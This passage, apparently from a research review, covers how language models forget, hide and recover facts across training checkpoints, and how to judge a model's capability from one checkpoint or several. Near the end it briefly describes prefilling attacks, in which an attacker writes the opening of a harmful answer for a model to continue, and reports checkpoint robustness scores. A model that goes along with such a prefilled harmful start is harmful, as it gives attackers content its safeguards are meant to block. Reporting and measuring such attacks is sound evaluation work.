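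That is the reverse of displacement, in which the model learns the rare right answer first. The recovery also depends on repeated passes over the data, which show the model every rare association many times. In ordinary pretraining, a rare fact may not appear often enough for the model to recover it. Huang and colleagues also found that recovery took longer with larger datasets.

Two other studies find that models tend to learn the more common pattern first. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), OLMo-2 1B was already relying on a frequency heuristic to compare two things within the first 1,000 steps. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) trained a model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. When the model ended up preferring the wrong sentence, it had usually preferred it since early in training, so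 many final errors are probably not right answers that the model learned and then lost.

The clearest case of the full sequence comes from children. Some first say "went", then switch to "goed" as they learn the regular past tense, and later return to "went". Like a fact, "went" is a single item, and the pattern that replaces it is far more common. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, treats this as a general problem of how learning a regular pattern affects exceptions that a learner already knows. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) recounts that many irregular verbs switch back and forth between the right form and the regular one, rather than all failing together.

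Researchers could directly test whether displacement causes these losses by using models with public checkpoints and training data. For each fact that a model gets right and later gets wrong, they could record the log-probabilities of both answers at each checkpoint and count how often the corpus links each answer to the subject. If displacement is the cause, the new answer should usually be the more common one, and the log-probability of the right answer should hold steady or rise while that of the wrong answer overtakes it.

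## Whether a lost answer has been erased

A model that stops giving a right answer may still have the information in its weights. There are three possibilities:

- *Overwriting*: later training has destroyed the link between the subject and the answer.
- *Lost access*: the link survives, but the prompt no longer activates it.
- *Displacement*: the prompt still activates the link, but a rival answer has become more probable.

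All three turn a right answer into a wrong one. To tell them apart, researchers need other measurements.

| Measurement | Overwriting | Lost access | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability of the right answer | As low as if the model had never seen the fact | Low with some wordings, high with others | Still raised, but below the rival's |
| Recognising the answer in a list | No better than for an unknown fact | Often still possible | Possible, unless the list includes the rival |
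| Relearning | As slow as learning a new fact | Faster | Faster |
| Return without seeing the fact again | Only by luck | Possible, if training changes how the model handles the prompt | Possible, if the rival weakens |

An answer can be lost in more than one of these ways at once. Later training may weaken the link to the right answer without destroying it, which makes it easier for a rival answer to outrank it. Lost access and displacement are also hard to tell apart, because a model that misses the right answer always gives some other one.

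### Passages that disappear and return during pretraining

The most direct evidence from pretraining concerns passages of text rather than facts. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two models whose checkpoints, training data and data order are public. They picked passages that appeared once, early in training, and kept only those that a compression program could shrink by less than a fifth, which excludes lists and repetitive text.

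At each checkpoint, the model received 32 tokens of a passage and continued it with the most probable token at every step. The measure of error was the number of edits (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced) needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the original text.

One study tested Pythia every 3,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000, or from 7% to 30% of its training. The model could not reproduce the vast majority of passages at either of the first two checkpoints. It stopped reproducing some of the others and later reproduced them again, although it had not seen them again in training. Between neighbouring checkpoints, improvements were about as common as deteriorations of the same size, and the average number of edits needed to correct the model's output showed no trend.

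Steady erasure would have produced more deteriorations than improvements. The flat average is weaker evidence, because a passage that the model can't reproduce already needs nearly the maximum number of edits and can hardly get worse. Much of the fading after a single exposure could also have happened before the first test.

A second experiment tested whether the weights contained passages that the model did not output. Duan and colleagues chose passages that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and kept the best continuation. These continuations were about as accurate as those from the model at step 19,000.

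The noise did not recover passages that the model never reproduced during this period, or passages that it had not yet read. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not recover the hidden passages. A single near tie between two tokens is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, since random sampling would often have picked the right token. The model also gave the hidden passages much lower surprisal than the ones it never reproduced. If the hidden passages had been completely overwritten, none of these results would be expected.

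However, the noise experiment used passages that the model failed to reproduce at step 10,000 but reproduced later, whether or not it had reproduced them before step 10,000. The experiment therefore shows that weights can hold text that the model doesn't output, which is slightly different from showing that lost text survives.

Similar passages elsewhere in the training data may also have contributed to these returns. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis after excluding passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text. But two of their printed examples are a chat bot's standard reply and a blog's legal disclaimer. Such texts often recur in slightly different wording, which this filter could miss.

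### Returns that depend on later text

An experiment on email addresses shows how much related text can matter. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They trained GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text with real addresses inserted once each. They also tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

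Researchers gave a language model 25,000 short snippets of web text after each tenth of its training and searched its continuations for addresses from the training data. The model repeatedly stopped producing addresses it had produced earlier, and some of these later reappeared. Other addresses did not appear at the first checkpoint after the model had seen them but did appear at a later one. Late in training, these delayed appearances outnumbered immediate ones by about three to one.

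To find out why some addresses appeared only after a delay, Borkar and colleagues studied 177 of them. For each address, they removed all text containing the names in it, then retrained the model over the stretch of training in which the address had appeared. Only 10 of the 177 still appeared.

Some of the 177 addresses would have failed to appear after any change to the data. In a smaller test on four addresses, an address appeared in only about 36% of trials after retraining on different text. At that rate, about 63 of the 177 would still have appeared, so the missing names probably account for much of the drop.

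An email address is often a person's name and a common domain, so text that mentions the name can supply most of it. Borkar and colleagues ran the removal test on delayed addresses only, but they observed the same kind of overlap when forgotten addresses came back. Facts could behave similarly, since an article about parliament in Canberra may strengthen the city's link with Australia without calling it the capital. Removing every sentence that states a fact would therefore not be enough to show that the fact returned without help from related text.

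### Invented facts taught one after another

More detailed evidence comes from training after pretraining, when researchers can choose both the old and the new facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. Some runs repeated one statement of each fact in two formats, and others used 24 varied examples per fact. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts in the runs with repeated statements and 46% in the runs with varied examples.

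In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about an invented fact, but the original statement kept a median of 69% of its log-probability gain. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 (68.8%) contained material from another invented fact taught later.

This looks like displacement, and a further experiment supports that reading. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, and changed the training format of each part separately. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 percentage points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference.

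The 69% may overstate how much of each fact survived. It is measured against the statement's log-probability before any teaching, so it would include any general rise in the probability of short, odd statements of this kind. Measuring that rise on invented statements the model had never seen would show how much of the 69% it accounts for. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they did not show the failed facts could be recovered. The training also reduced accuracy on a set of unrelated problems, which fell from 81% to 62% even in the runs with varied examples.

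### A shift that hides many facts at once

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, recovered lost facts and identified part of the mechanism. They divided 4,000 invented people into two groups, A and B, and drew each group's answers, such as cities and employers, from a different half of the possible answers. They trained a small transformer on these people's biographies until it answered correctly about every fact, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers came only from group B's half.

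Recall of group A's facts collapsed to 12%, partly recovered even though the model never saw group A again, and then slowly declined. At the low point, for 86% of group A's facts, the model still ranked the right answer above all the others in the same half of the answers. It had become biased towards the other half, but its preferences within each half had hardly changed.

This happens because all the prompts share a structure. Training the model to complete "The hometown of" followed by a new name also changes how it completes the same words followed by an old name. Palit and colleagues therefore split the change in the model's raw scores into two parts:

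change in scores = common part + part specific to the fact

The common part is the average change over all group A facts of the same type. The table shows the split for one fact, with invented scores.

| | Right answer | Best rival in the same half | Best rival in the other half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score before fine-tuning | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Common part of the change | −1 | −1 | +6 |
| Specific part of the change | 0 | +1 | +1 |
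| Score at the low point | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Score without the common part | 10 | 7 | 6 |

At the low point, the right answer ranks below one from the other half, but it ranks first again once we subtract the common part. In the real model, the same subtraction removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

The partial recovery depends on *normalization*, a step that rescales the model's internal activity to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, the activity that distinguishes one person from another shrinks as the common shift grows. This helps the model at first, when it is still wrong about each new person. Once it has learned the new people individually, the shift hurts its performance, and further training reduces it. Nothing similar reverses the changes specific to each fact, so they accumulate.

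The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B on 422 real facts, 87% of which it knew before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on invented people in some runs and on little-known real products in others. At various steps, they took the change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning and removed its *top direction*, the single pattern that accounts for the largest share of the change. As a control, they removed a random pattern of the same size.

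| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | With the top direction removed | With a random direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

In the runs on real products, training alone never restored recall of the old facts, but the edit restored most of what was missing. Most of the missing facts were therefore still in the weights, so a fact's failure to return during training doesn't show that it was erased.

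The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so the researchers checked whether it had simply undone the fine-tuning. They compared an edited and an unedited model that each recalled 66% of the new facts. The edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the unedited one 72%.

How far this applies to pretraining depends on the data. When the new people's answers came from both halves, the small transformer showed a slow decline rather than a sudden collapse. An ordinary pretraining batch mixes many subjects and kinds of answer, so it should resemble this case. A shift that hides many facts together is more likely when the training mixture changes suddenly, as it did in the Marin run.

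### Quick suppression and slow drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long information stays in a model after the behaviour it supports is lost. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol had several equivalent expansions (six in the main experiment), then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six.

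The models soon stopped producing the excluded forms, but still treated them as equivalent to the others when given them in a prompt. They began to lose that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes respond differently to the learning rate. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the distance it moves is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. If the updates point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The time needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore:

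- under a consistent push, proportional to 1 / learning rate
- under random updates, proportional to 1 / (learning rate)²

The number of steps needed to suppress an answer was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number needed to lose the stored information was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore make suppression take about ten times as many steps, and the loss of stored information about a hundred times as many. If pretraining follows the same rules, annealing the learning rate protects what a model has stored much better than it protects the model's current answers.

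Luo and colleagues also tested relearning, using a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, it had stopped writing French. The model recovered at once when the researchers added French back before its internal representations had begun to deteriorate, but it relearned much less readily after that point. The loss can thus begin as suppression and later become closer to erasure.

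A language is much larger than a fact, and many words and contexts support it. The fine-tuning data also contained no French, while a fact usually still appears now and then in a pretraining corpus. The order of events may carry over to facts more reliably than the timing.

### Evidence for overwriting

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, argue that learning new facts corrupts old ones where the model stores them. Their model had 44 million parameters and learned biographies of 64,000 invented people. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

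Two observations suggest that the damage occurs in the feed-forward networks, which hold many of a model's associations. First, the attention patterns that find the name in a prompt and pass information to the answer hardly changed, which is evidence against one way a model could keep an answer but lose access to it. Second, the same collapse occurred in a tiny feed-forward network with no attention. After it had learned 8,192 random pairings, teaching it new ones damaged the old. Training the larger model further on people it already knew did not cause a rapid drop, so learning new associations does more damage than further training on familiar ones.

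However, damage to the weights that store a fact doesn't necessarily erase it. Palit and colleagues found that the common shift acts on these same weights, and that subtracting it restores the old answers. But that shift depends on the new answers being concentrated in one region. If Zucchet and colleagues drew the new people's details from the same lists as those of the earlier ones, as their setup suggests, the shift can't easily explain the collapse they saw. Their model also had many more people to remember, so new associations may have interfered more with individual old ones.

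Average surprisal can also overstate how much a model has lost, because confident errors raise it sharply. After the collapse, the model still answered some questions correctly, even though its average surprisal on the old answers had risen close to that of a model that knows only how common each answer is. If there are 200 equally common answers, guessing gives a surprisal of 5.3 nats. A model could reach the same average by knowing 40% of the facts perfectly and giving the right answers to the rest a surprisal of 8.8 nats each.

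Some performance also returned without repetition of the old biographies, mainly at low learning rates. But when Zucchet and colleagues kept switching the training data to new groups of people, the model's knowledge of the early groups eventually disappeared. This is the best evidence here that an association can be lost for good, although they tested only the model's predictions and did not try to reteach or recover the missing facts.

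### Recognising an answer without producing it

Models can usually recognise a correct answer for longer than they can produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts to eight already trained models, then trained them on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge whether a proposed answer was right declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models.

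This doesn't rule out partial overwriting. The models had learned to judge answers before they could produce them, so judging seems to need a weaker link, and a link that has lost most of its strength could still support it. The surprisal of the original training sentences rose as the models stopped producing the answers, which also suggests that the links had weakened. In the sequence of twenty facts, by contrast, most of the log-probability gain survived.

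When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. This result is expected if the new answer displaces the old one without erasing it.

Finished models also contain many facts that they fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to where the fact appears. They counted it as *known* if the model answered four short questions about it, two asking for the answer and two giving the answer and asking for the subject.

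GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Letting the models reason first reduced the failures to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that such models encoded but could not recall directly, and a far smaller share of those they did not encode.

The gap between encoding and recall was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited. A rare fact that a model gets wrong may therefore still be in its weights.

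The definitions account for some of the overall gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. If a model had an independent 93% chance of passing each question, it would pass all four for only 75% of facts. The article text may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't tell whether a fact that a model fails to recall was once easier to recall or was always hard.

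### The likeliest explanation in pretraining

For pretraining itself, the evidence best supports the explanation that the model's link to the correct answer weakens and a competing answer then ranks above it. The gradual fading of inserted text and the noise experiment both conflict with the idea that a wrong answer means the information is gone.

The temporary losses in Olmo 3 suggest the same thing, because links that were still partly intact would make lost facts easy to recover. But the training text probably mentioned many of these facts again, so the model may have relearned some of them.

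Complete overwriting remains plausible for text that appears only early in training. The clearest example is the text that the *Hubble* models were trained on only in the first quarter of training. Tests on it measured log-probabilities as well as answers, so displacement alone is an unlikely explanation.

Of the possible explanations for forgetting during pretraining, lost access has the least evidence, mainly because few researchers have looked for it. A first test that takes little compute would be to ask about each lost fact in several wordings at successive checkpoints.

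### An experiment that could decide

The clearest test is how quickly a model relearns a lost fact, because relearning speed can reveal traces too weak to affect the model's answers. Researchers could make two copies of a public checkpoint and continue pretraining both on the same ordinary text. They would also write a set of invented facts and divide them at random into two halves. Copy 1 would see one half and copy 2 the other, until each reliably gave the right answers for its half.

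Both copies would then train on ordinary text until neither could answer questions about its facts, however they were worded. Next, the researchers would show both copies all the facts, a few times each, and record how quickly each copy learned to answer correctly. Each copy would be relearning its own half of the facts and learning the other copy's half for the first time, so differences in difficulty between facts and the effects of general practice with invented facts would largely cancel out.

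If the copies learned old and new facts equally fast, overwriting would be the best explanation. If they learned the old facts faster, some trace of those facts would have survived, and measurements taken before relearning could help identify the cause of the loss. A right answer whose log-probability was still raised, but slightly below that of another answer, would suggest displacement. If the model gave the right answer only after a longer prompt, such as the opening of the original passage, that would suggest lost access.

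The experiment would need several pairs of copies, since changing even one row of text can make two runs diverge. Before relearning begins, the researchers could also continue some runs on ordinary text and count how many lost answers return without relearning. Each copy's accuracy on facts it had never seen would show how many right answers to expect by luck.

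## Judging capability from one checkpoint or several

A fact can stay in a model's weights after the model stops giving it as an answer, and an earlier checkpoint may correctly answer a question that the final one gets wrong. How much this matters for interpreting a test score depends on what the reader wants to measure.

### What a score is supposed to show

People use the same test score to answer three different questions:

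- *What does the released model do?* A company choosing a model to answer its customers' questions needs to know this.
- *What could someone get its weights to do?* This matters to a safety evaluator if the weights are public, because other people can reword prompts, fine-tune the model or edit its weights.
- *What can the training recipe teach?* A developer planning another run with similar data and settings needs to know this.

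A test of the final checkpoint directly measures only what the released model can do, and only if the developers released that checkpoint. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of A.X K2 averaged the weights of the last six pretraining checkpoints and released the result as the base model. A test of the last checkpoint alone would therefore measure a slightly different model from the one people can download.

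A score is only a minimum for what someone could get from the weights, since a better prompt or some fine-tuning may bring out more. Palit and colleagues raised OLMo 2 1B's recall of old facts from 28% to 77% by removing a single pattern from the changes fine-tuning had made.

Finding out what a model can learn from a training recipe requires testing earlier checkpoints, and preferably more than one run. Olmo 3 7B answered 65.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly at the end of pretraining, but it answered between about 71% and 80% of them correctly at least once across four checkpoints. A model from a second run with the same recipe would probably answer a partly different set of questions correctly, as happened in the repeated Pythia runs.

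### From 81% to zero and back

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found far larger swings than any in the factual tests. They followed two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Apertus, another model family with public checkpoints, using tests in which following an apparent pattern gives a wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers count up from 1, followed by a new problem such as 68 − 62. The right answer is 6, but continuing the count gives 33.

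Olmo 3 32B got 81% of these problems right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematics and general knowledge, stayed stable. Wen and colleagues call these sudden changes *mode-hopping*. Someone who tested only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the pattern always misleads the model.

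Another test gives the model about 90 minor facts about Hitler without naming him. From two trillion tokens onwards, the 32B model could name him about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that depend on knowing who he is, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The test had only five questions per person, each asked 200 times, so a single question could move the score by 20 points.

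These tests measure how a model uses its prompt, not which facts it has stored. At 2.19 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 32B could probably still subtract, but the answer suggested by the pattern had become more likely than the right one. That looks like displacement, and it explains how a whole test can fail at once. In all 494 problems, following the pattern gives a wrong answer, so one change in how strongly the model follows it can flip every answer.

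The wrong answers that compete with the correct one differ from one factual question to another. If a model starts naming Sydney instead of Canberra as Australia's capital, we have no reason to expect its answer about tungsten to change too. We should therefore not expect accuracy on a factual benchmark to collapse in this way, even if many individual answers change.

One of the tests comes closer to measuring factual knowledge. It gives the model a few claims that are obviously true or false, then has it judge surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Accuracy on these surprising claims also rose and fell during pretraining. The model may have lost and regained facts, or it may have kept them but sometimes judged claims by how plausible they sounded.

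### Rival explanations for the swings

Evaluation noise is an unlikely cause, because it should also have affected results on the ordinary datasets, and Wen and colleagues averaged each result over four random choices of examples. Badly formatted answers can't explain the arithmetic result either, because the researchers directly compared the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting wrong one.

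Marking answers right or wrong can turn a small change near a tie into a large swing in the score, so they then scored the difference between the two probabilities instead. The large swings remained, so near ties can't explain them.

A third possibility is that a high learning rate makes the weights fluctuate. Wen and colleagues trained checkpoints of the 32B model for one more step on random pretraining text. The answers' probabilities hardly changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01, more than 30 times the peak rate used for Olmo 3 7B.

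This rules out a bounce from one step to the next, but it is weaker evidence against a slower drift. With batches of about eight million tokens, checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart are separated by some 2,500 steps. The researchers therefore also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. If the model were only fluctuating around a fixed point, averaging should have removed most of the swings, but it made them smaller without eliminating them.

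Wen and colleagues suggest instead that general methods and shallow patterns compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one the model follows. They tested this by continuing to train one checkpoint on different selections of text. Accuracy stayed high when the model trained on text that had favoured the right answer in the original run, and low when it trained on text that had favoured the pattern. When the text was chosen at random, the model kept switching between the two.

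This is good evidence that the choice of text can control the swings, although the experiment used only one test and one starting checkpoint. It is less clear why the original run switched so sharply. The developers had shuffled the training text, so any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should have had nearly the same mixture. Repeating the same stretch from slightly different starting weights would show whether the text alone determines the outcome.

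### A better starting point for further training

Wen and colleagues next asked whether their tests could identify checkpoints that respond better to fine-tuning. They chose two checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, the four-option science test, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoints of both the main pretraining run and the stage that followed it.

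Guessing gives 25% on GPQA, so neither model did very well. If each model either knew an answer or guessed, the model that scored 36.3% knew about 15% of the answers and the one that scored 29.8% knew about 6%.

The earlier checkpoint also became safer than the later one after a separate round of general fine-tuning. It scored 53% for robustness to *prefilling attacks*, compared with 21% for the later checkpoint. In these attacks, an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

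If these results hold up, the final checkpoint isn't always the best one to build on. But they compare only a few starting points, and one checkpoint's strong result could be partly luck. When checkpoints close to the original two were also tested, the one at 4.5 trillion tokens still came out best. A more convincing test would be to fine-tune a dozen checkpoints several times each and check whether their scores on tests that take little compute predict the results.

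There is some independent evidence that longer pretraining can produce a worse starting point. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on mathematics. When pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens, accuracy on other kinds of reasoning declined by several measures.

### Checkpoints saved before the learning rate has fallen

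Qi and colleagues trained a separate model for each length of pretraining instead of saving checkpoints from one long run. They point out that an intermediate checkpoint may perform worse than it should because the learning rate has not finished falling.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports on a model trained for 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, averaging the weights of recent checkpoints raised benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. This advantage shrank as the developers lowered the rate over the last five trillion tokens, and it had almost disappeared by the end. Individual checkpoints had apparently been underperforming by a few points, and lowering the learning rate fixed this.

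Comparing an unannealed checkpoint with an annealed final model can distort counts of gains and losses. The checkpoint may miss facts that it would recall after a short annealing phase, and these then look like gains from the later text. A checkpoint can also get an answer right because of a temporary fluctuation in its weights. If annealing removes the fluctuation, the change looks like a loss.

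Training a separate model for each training length is the cleanest way to compare averages, but it takes a lot of compute. Runs of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 billion tokens total 630 billion, almost twice as many as a single run of 320 billion with saved checkpoints. Separate runs are also of little use for finding when a model lost a particular fact, because the model trained on 160 billion tokens is not a later version of the one trained on 80 billion.

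Annealing a copy of each saved checkpoint lets researchers compare several points in a single run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses cooldowns of five billion tokens, and at that length annealing four checkpoints would add only 20 billion tokens. The cooldown text can also teach or displace facts, so every copy should be trained on the same text.

Averaging weights is cheaper still. To see why it resembles annealing, let θ₁ be the weights at one checkpoint, and let *u*₂ and *u*₃ be the changes that lead to the next two:

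θ₂ = θ₁ + *u*₂

θ₃ = θ₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃

average = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) / 3 = θ₁ + ⅔*u*₂ + ⅓*u*₃

The average includes all of the early training but only two-thirds of the later change *u*₂ and one-third of the next change, *u*₃, which resembles the effect of a falling learning rate. *WSM* (2025) uses this similarity to develop a method for choosing averages that imitate particular learning-rate schedules. The match is only approximate because training computed *u*₃ after applying all of *u*₂, and a lower learning rate would have put the model at a different point.

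Averaging checkpoints should therefore help less after a cooldown. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) averaged checkpoints from the end of annealing and found only small improvements, on German tests.

For individual facts, an averaged model is useful but can't replace the checkpoints themselves, because it is a new model and may give an answer that none of them gave. If only one of six checkpoints gives the correct answer, the averaged model may well get it wrong. Averaging nearby weights also does not always remove large swings, as the arithmetic test showed.

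### Averaging scores over late checkpoints

Researchers can also average test scores across checkpoints instead of averaging the weights. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined how much scores vary near the end of training. On ARC Challenge, the highest and lowest scores among the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model were 1.7 points apart. A one-point difference between two models on this test could therefore depend on which checkpoints the researchers picked.

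The team defines a benchmark's *noise* as the standard deviation of a model's scores at its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. Its *signal* is the largest difference in score between any two comparable models, divided by the models' average score. If a model's last five checkpoints score 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41, the noise is about 0.71/40, or 1.8%. If comparable models average 40 and range from 36 to 44, the signal is 8/40, or 20%, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 11.

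Using models trained on 25 different corpora, the researchers tested whether this ratio shows when small models can predict which training data will work best for larger ones. Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often two corpora ranked in the same order for small and large models. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also made these predictions more accurate.

A low-noise benchmark is good for ranking models, but their individual answers may still be unstable. If 100 out of 1,000 answers flip between two checkpoints, and each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the number of correct answers will typically change by only about 10, or one percentage point.

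Heineman and colleagues also recommend replacing accuracy with measures based on probability, which tend to be less noisy. These measures are useful for comparing training recipes, but they can mislead anyone who wants to know which facts a model will state, because the probability of a right answer can rise while a competing answer overtakes it.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) shows how judging a model from a single checkpoint can mislead. The researchers tested whether a short warm-up on artificial symbol sequences improves a language model. For each of 12 combinations of model size and training data, they compared results with and without the warm-up, first at the last checkpoint and then averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

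| | General benchmarks | Grammar test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combinations in which the sign of the effect changed | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Average difference between the two estimates | 0.54 points | 1.50 points |

In one combination, the warm-up seemed to improve grammar by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint, but the average effect over six checkpoints was −0.28. The two estimates had opposite signs in six of 12 comparisons, as many as expected by chance, even though the average includes the last checkpoint, which should make the estimates agree more often. The last checkpoint alone was therefore almost useless for telling whether the warm-up helped on the grammar test.

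Some of the disagreement may be real rather than noise. The learning rate fell only in the last tenth of training, so the last checkpoint was annealed and the other five were not. An average over the second half of training also describes a model that has had less training than the final one. A narrower window near the end would be better for judging a finished model.

More checkpoints from one run can't show what would happen in another. But Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores fluctuate more across late checkpoints also tend to vary more between runs with different starting weights or data order, so late checkpoints can indicate which benchmarks need repeated runs.

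Averaging a model's results on a single question across several checkpoints gives the rate at which it answers correctly. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested seven models with between 150 million and 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and computer code. Many of the individual answers they plotted kept alternating between right and wrong late in training. If a model answers a question correctly at seven of the last ten checkpoints, its average score of 0.7 describes this alternation better than the result from the last checkpoint alone.

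Nishida and colleagues measured instability by the average change in score from one checkpoint to the next. If a question's scores are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the changes are 1, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.67. Over the last fifth of training, this average did not consistently decrease as models got larger. Olmo 3 32B, by contrast, lost a smaller share of its answers than the 7B model. The difference may come from the tests, since Nishida and colleagues mainly used multiple-choice questions, where guesses are often right.

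### Letting several checkpoints vote

Another option is to keep several checkpoints and combine their answers. Nishida and colleagues did this on multiple-choice tests by taking a vote among up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints. Voting made scores steadier and often slightly higher, although averaging the checkpoints' weights tended to raise scores more.

If three of five late checkpoints answer a question correctly, a vote among them gives the right answer, even though their average score is only 0.6. If only two are correct and the other three make the same mistake, the vote gives the wrong answer. Voting therefore removes occasional errors, but it can also remove correct answers that only a minority of the checkpoints give.

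In *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, Stern and Weinshall (2024) tried to recover correct answers that image classifiers had lost during training. For each earlier checkpoint, they measured the share of images that it classified correctly but the final network got wrong. They then picked the checkpoint with the largest share and took a weighted average of its probabilities and the final network's, choosing the weights on a separate set of images. They repeated this until accuracy stopped improving.

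The method raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, by 0.8 to 1.3 points for four kinds of network. It helped more when some training labels were wrong, with a gain of almost 13 points in one test.

Stern and Weinshall also tried a simple average over evenly spaced checkpoints, ignoring what each had forgotten. In four of six comparisons on data without added label errors, this average came within 0.3 points of their method. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from combining classifiers that make different mistakes, rather than from recovering forgotten answers. This also complicates the evidence from Temporal Sampling.

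Combining checkpoints is unlikely to reach the ever-correct rate, because a user without the answer key can't tell which checkpoint to trust. Confidence helps only a little. On TriviaQA questions that exactly one of two Olmo 3 7B checkpoints got right, the correct checkpoint was the more confident one only about 65% of the time. Running ten checkpoints also takes about ten times as much computation per question as running one. The combined score describes a system built from checkpoints saved during training, so it should not appear as the released model's score.

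### The case for studying the whole run

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study training itself instead of examining finished models and patching their faults. They describe a model as a snapshot of a process, and they want a theory of why training produces the behaviour it does. They propose three signs of progress: predicting a model's properties before training ends, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing a run to produce chosen properties.

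"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw later in training. Its tests found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Checkpoints from partway through a training run were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model would memorise.

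Researchers who examine only the final model can misjudge what causes its performance. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, who also worked on the position paper, gives the example of neurons in image networks that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. These neurons look essential in a finished network, but networks perform better when researchers prevent them from developing.

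Observing a training run does not establish causes by itself either. *How a model got its weights*, by Trott, describes attention heads in a small Pythia model that began focusing on helpful context words just as the model got better at distinguishing the senses of words like "lamb". To test whether the heads contributed to this ability, the researchers disabled them at each checkpoint. This had no effect early in training, before the ability appeared, and later reduced performance without eliminating it.

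Biderman and colleagues discuss the objection that developers can keep improving models by trial and error, without a theory of training. They accept that this has worked but argue that a fix found at one scale often fails at the next. The objection has some force for lost facts, because a developer who only wants a model to know a particular fact can teach it again without knowing when or why the model lost it. That knowledge becomes more useful if the next model is likely to lose the same kind of fact.

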